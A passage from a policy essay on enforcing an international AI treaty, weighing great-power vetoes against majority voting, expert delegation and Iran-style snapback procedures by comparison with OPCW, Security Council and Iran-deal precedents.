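A veto can also end an investigation. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint team with the OPCW to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including the one at Khan Shaykhun. In the autumn of 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, and the team shut down. An AI treaty that protected its inspectors from such a veto would let other governments learn what had happened, even if they could not agree on a response.

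There are good reasons to give great powers a veto. No majority could force the United States or China to close a data centre without risking a nuclear war, and neither country would be likely to join a treaty that allowed others to authorise an attack on it. But a veto seriously weakens deterrence, because a government that can block a finding against itself has much less to fear from cheating, as happened in the deterrence model when the council was deadlocked.

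### Ways around a deadlock

One solution is a standing authorisation, given before a crisis, as in Article XII, but members then give up control over how others use it. The United States and Britain invoked the 1990 authorisation against Iraq twelve years after Kuwait was freed. In 2011 the Council gave permission to protect Libyan civilians, and Russia and China complained that NATO had used it to help overthrow the government.

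A narrower permission would reduce this risk. From 2008 the Security Council let states pursue pirates into Somali waters with the Somali government's consent, but only for limited periods that the Council had to renew. The permission lapsed in 2022. An AI treaty could similarly authorise sabotage for a year at a time, and only against undeclared clusters above a certain size. Consent would be harder to get, since few governments would invite others to sabotage projects they were secretly running.

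Another option is to let experts decide. The draft allows the council to delegate powers to its technical body, which can already order a pause in a declared training run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. Whether a run has exceeded a numerical limit is a technical question that specialists could answer within hours. Governments would give up the chance to weigh the political consequences first, which matters little for a pause but a great deal for a missile strike. Delegation would save time without removing the veto, because each council member can overrule the technical body.

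Experts need protection from the governments they inspect. In April 2002 the United States persuaded the OPCW's members to dismiss its first director-general, José Bustani. He had been trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent inspectors there while Washington was considering war. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the next year, but he had already been replaced. The draft AI treaty would let the United States and China appoint the head of the technical body and recall him or her at any time.

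Majority voting removes the veto, and the OPCW has used it against a great power's wishes. In June 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to let its staff identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The staff blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017, and in April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote. The penalty was mild and came four years after the attacks, but no single state could block it.

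Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's even stronger rule, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues based their inspections on this convention but require consensus for one to go ahead. The convention's rule would be much better at exposing a breach. But a good voting rule does not guarantee that members will request inspections, and none requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

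Majority voting would not work in a council with two members, because either could block a decision. If the accused member could not vote, its accuser would decide alone. The council would have to be larger, and the United States and China would have to accept that other countries could outvote them. They might agree to this for inspections, but they are unlikely to agree to it for attacks on their own territory.

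The 2015 Iran deal contained a reversed veto, usually known as snapback, which worked much like the rule in the failed draft resolution on Iraq of March 2003. The Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran in Resolution 2231, but any party to the deal could bring them back:

1. A party notified the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council had 30 days to pass a resolution that continued the relief from sanctions.
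3. If it did not pass one, the old sanctions returned.

A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution in step 2, so Russia and China could not protect Iran.

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members replied that the United States was no longer a party, and the attempt failed. Britain, France and Germany were still parties when they gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted to continue the sanctions relief, and nine members voted against. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

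Snapback produced a binding decision in a month, which is very fast by the Security Council's standards, but Iran and two of the five permanent members, Russia and China, refused to recognise it. They argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and had not followed its procedure for settling disputes. Sanctions that China ignores do much less damage, since China buys most of Iran's oil.

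The right to use snapback expired on 18 October 2025, so the three governments had to use it by then or lose it. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors return and resumed talks with the United States. An expiry date keeps a country from facing a threat indefinitely, but it can also push governments to act before they are ready.

The accused country gives up the most under a reversed veto. That is tolerable when the penalty is an inspection, a trade restriction or the loss of chip licences, because members can undo these if the accusation proves wrong.

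This procedure would be much harder to accept if the penalty were sabotage. The United States could accuse China of a breach, veto the resolution clearing China, and claim 30 days later that the treaty permitted it to attack. China could do the same to the United States. Either country could in effect authorise its own attack, though its rival would have had a month's notice in which to copy its models.
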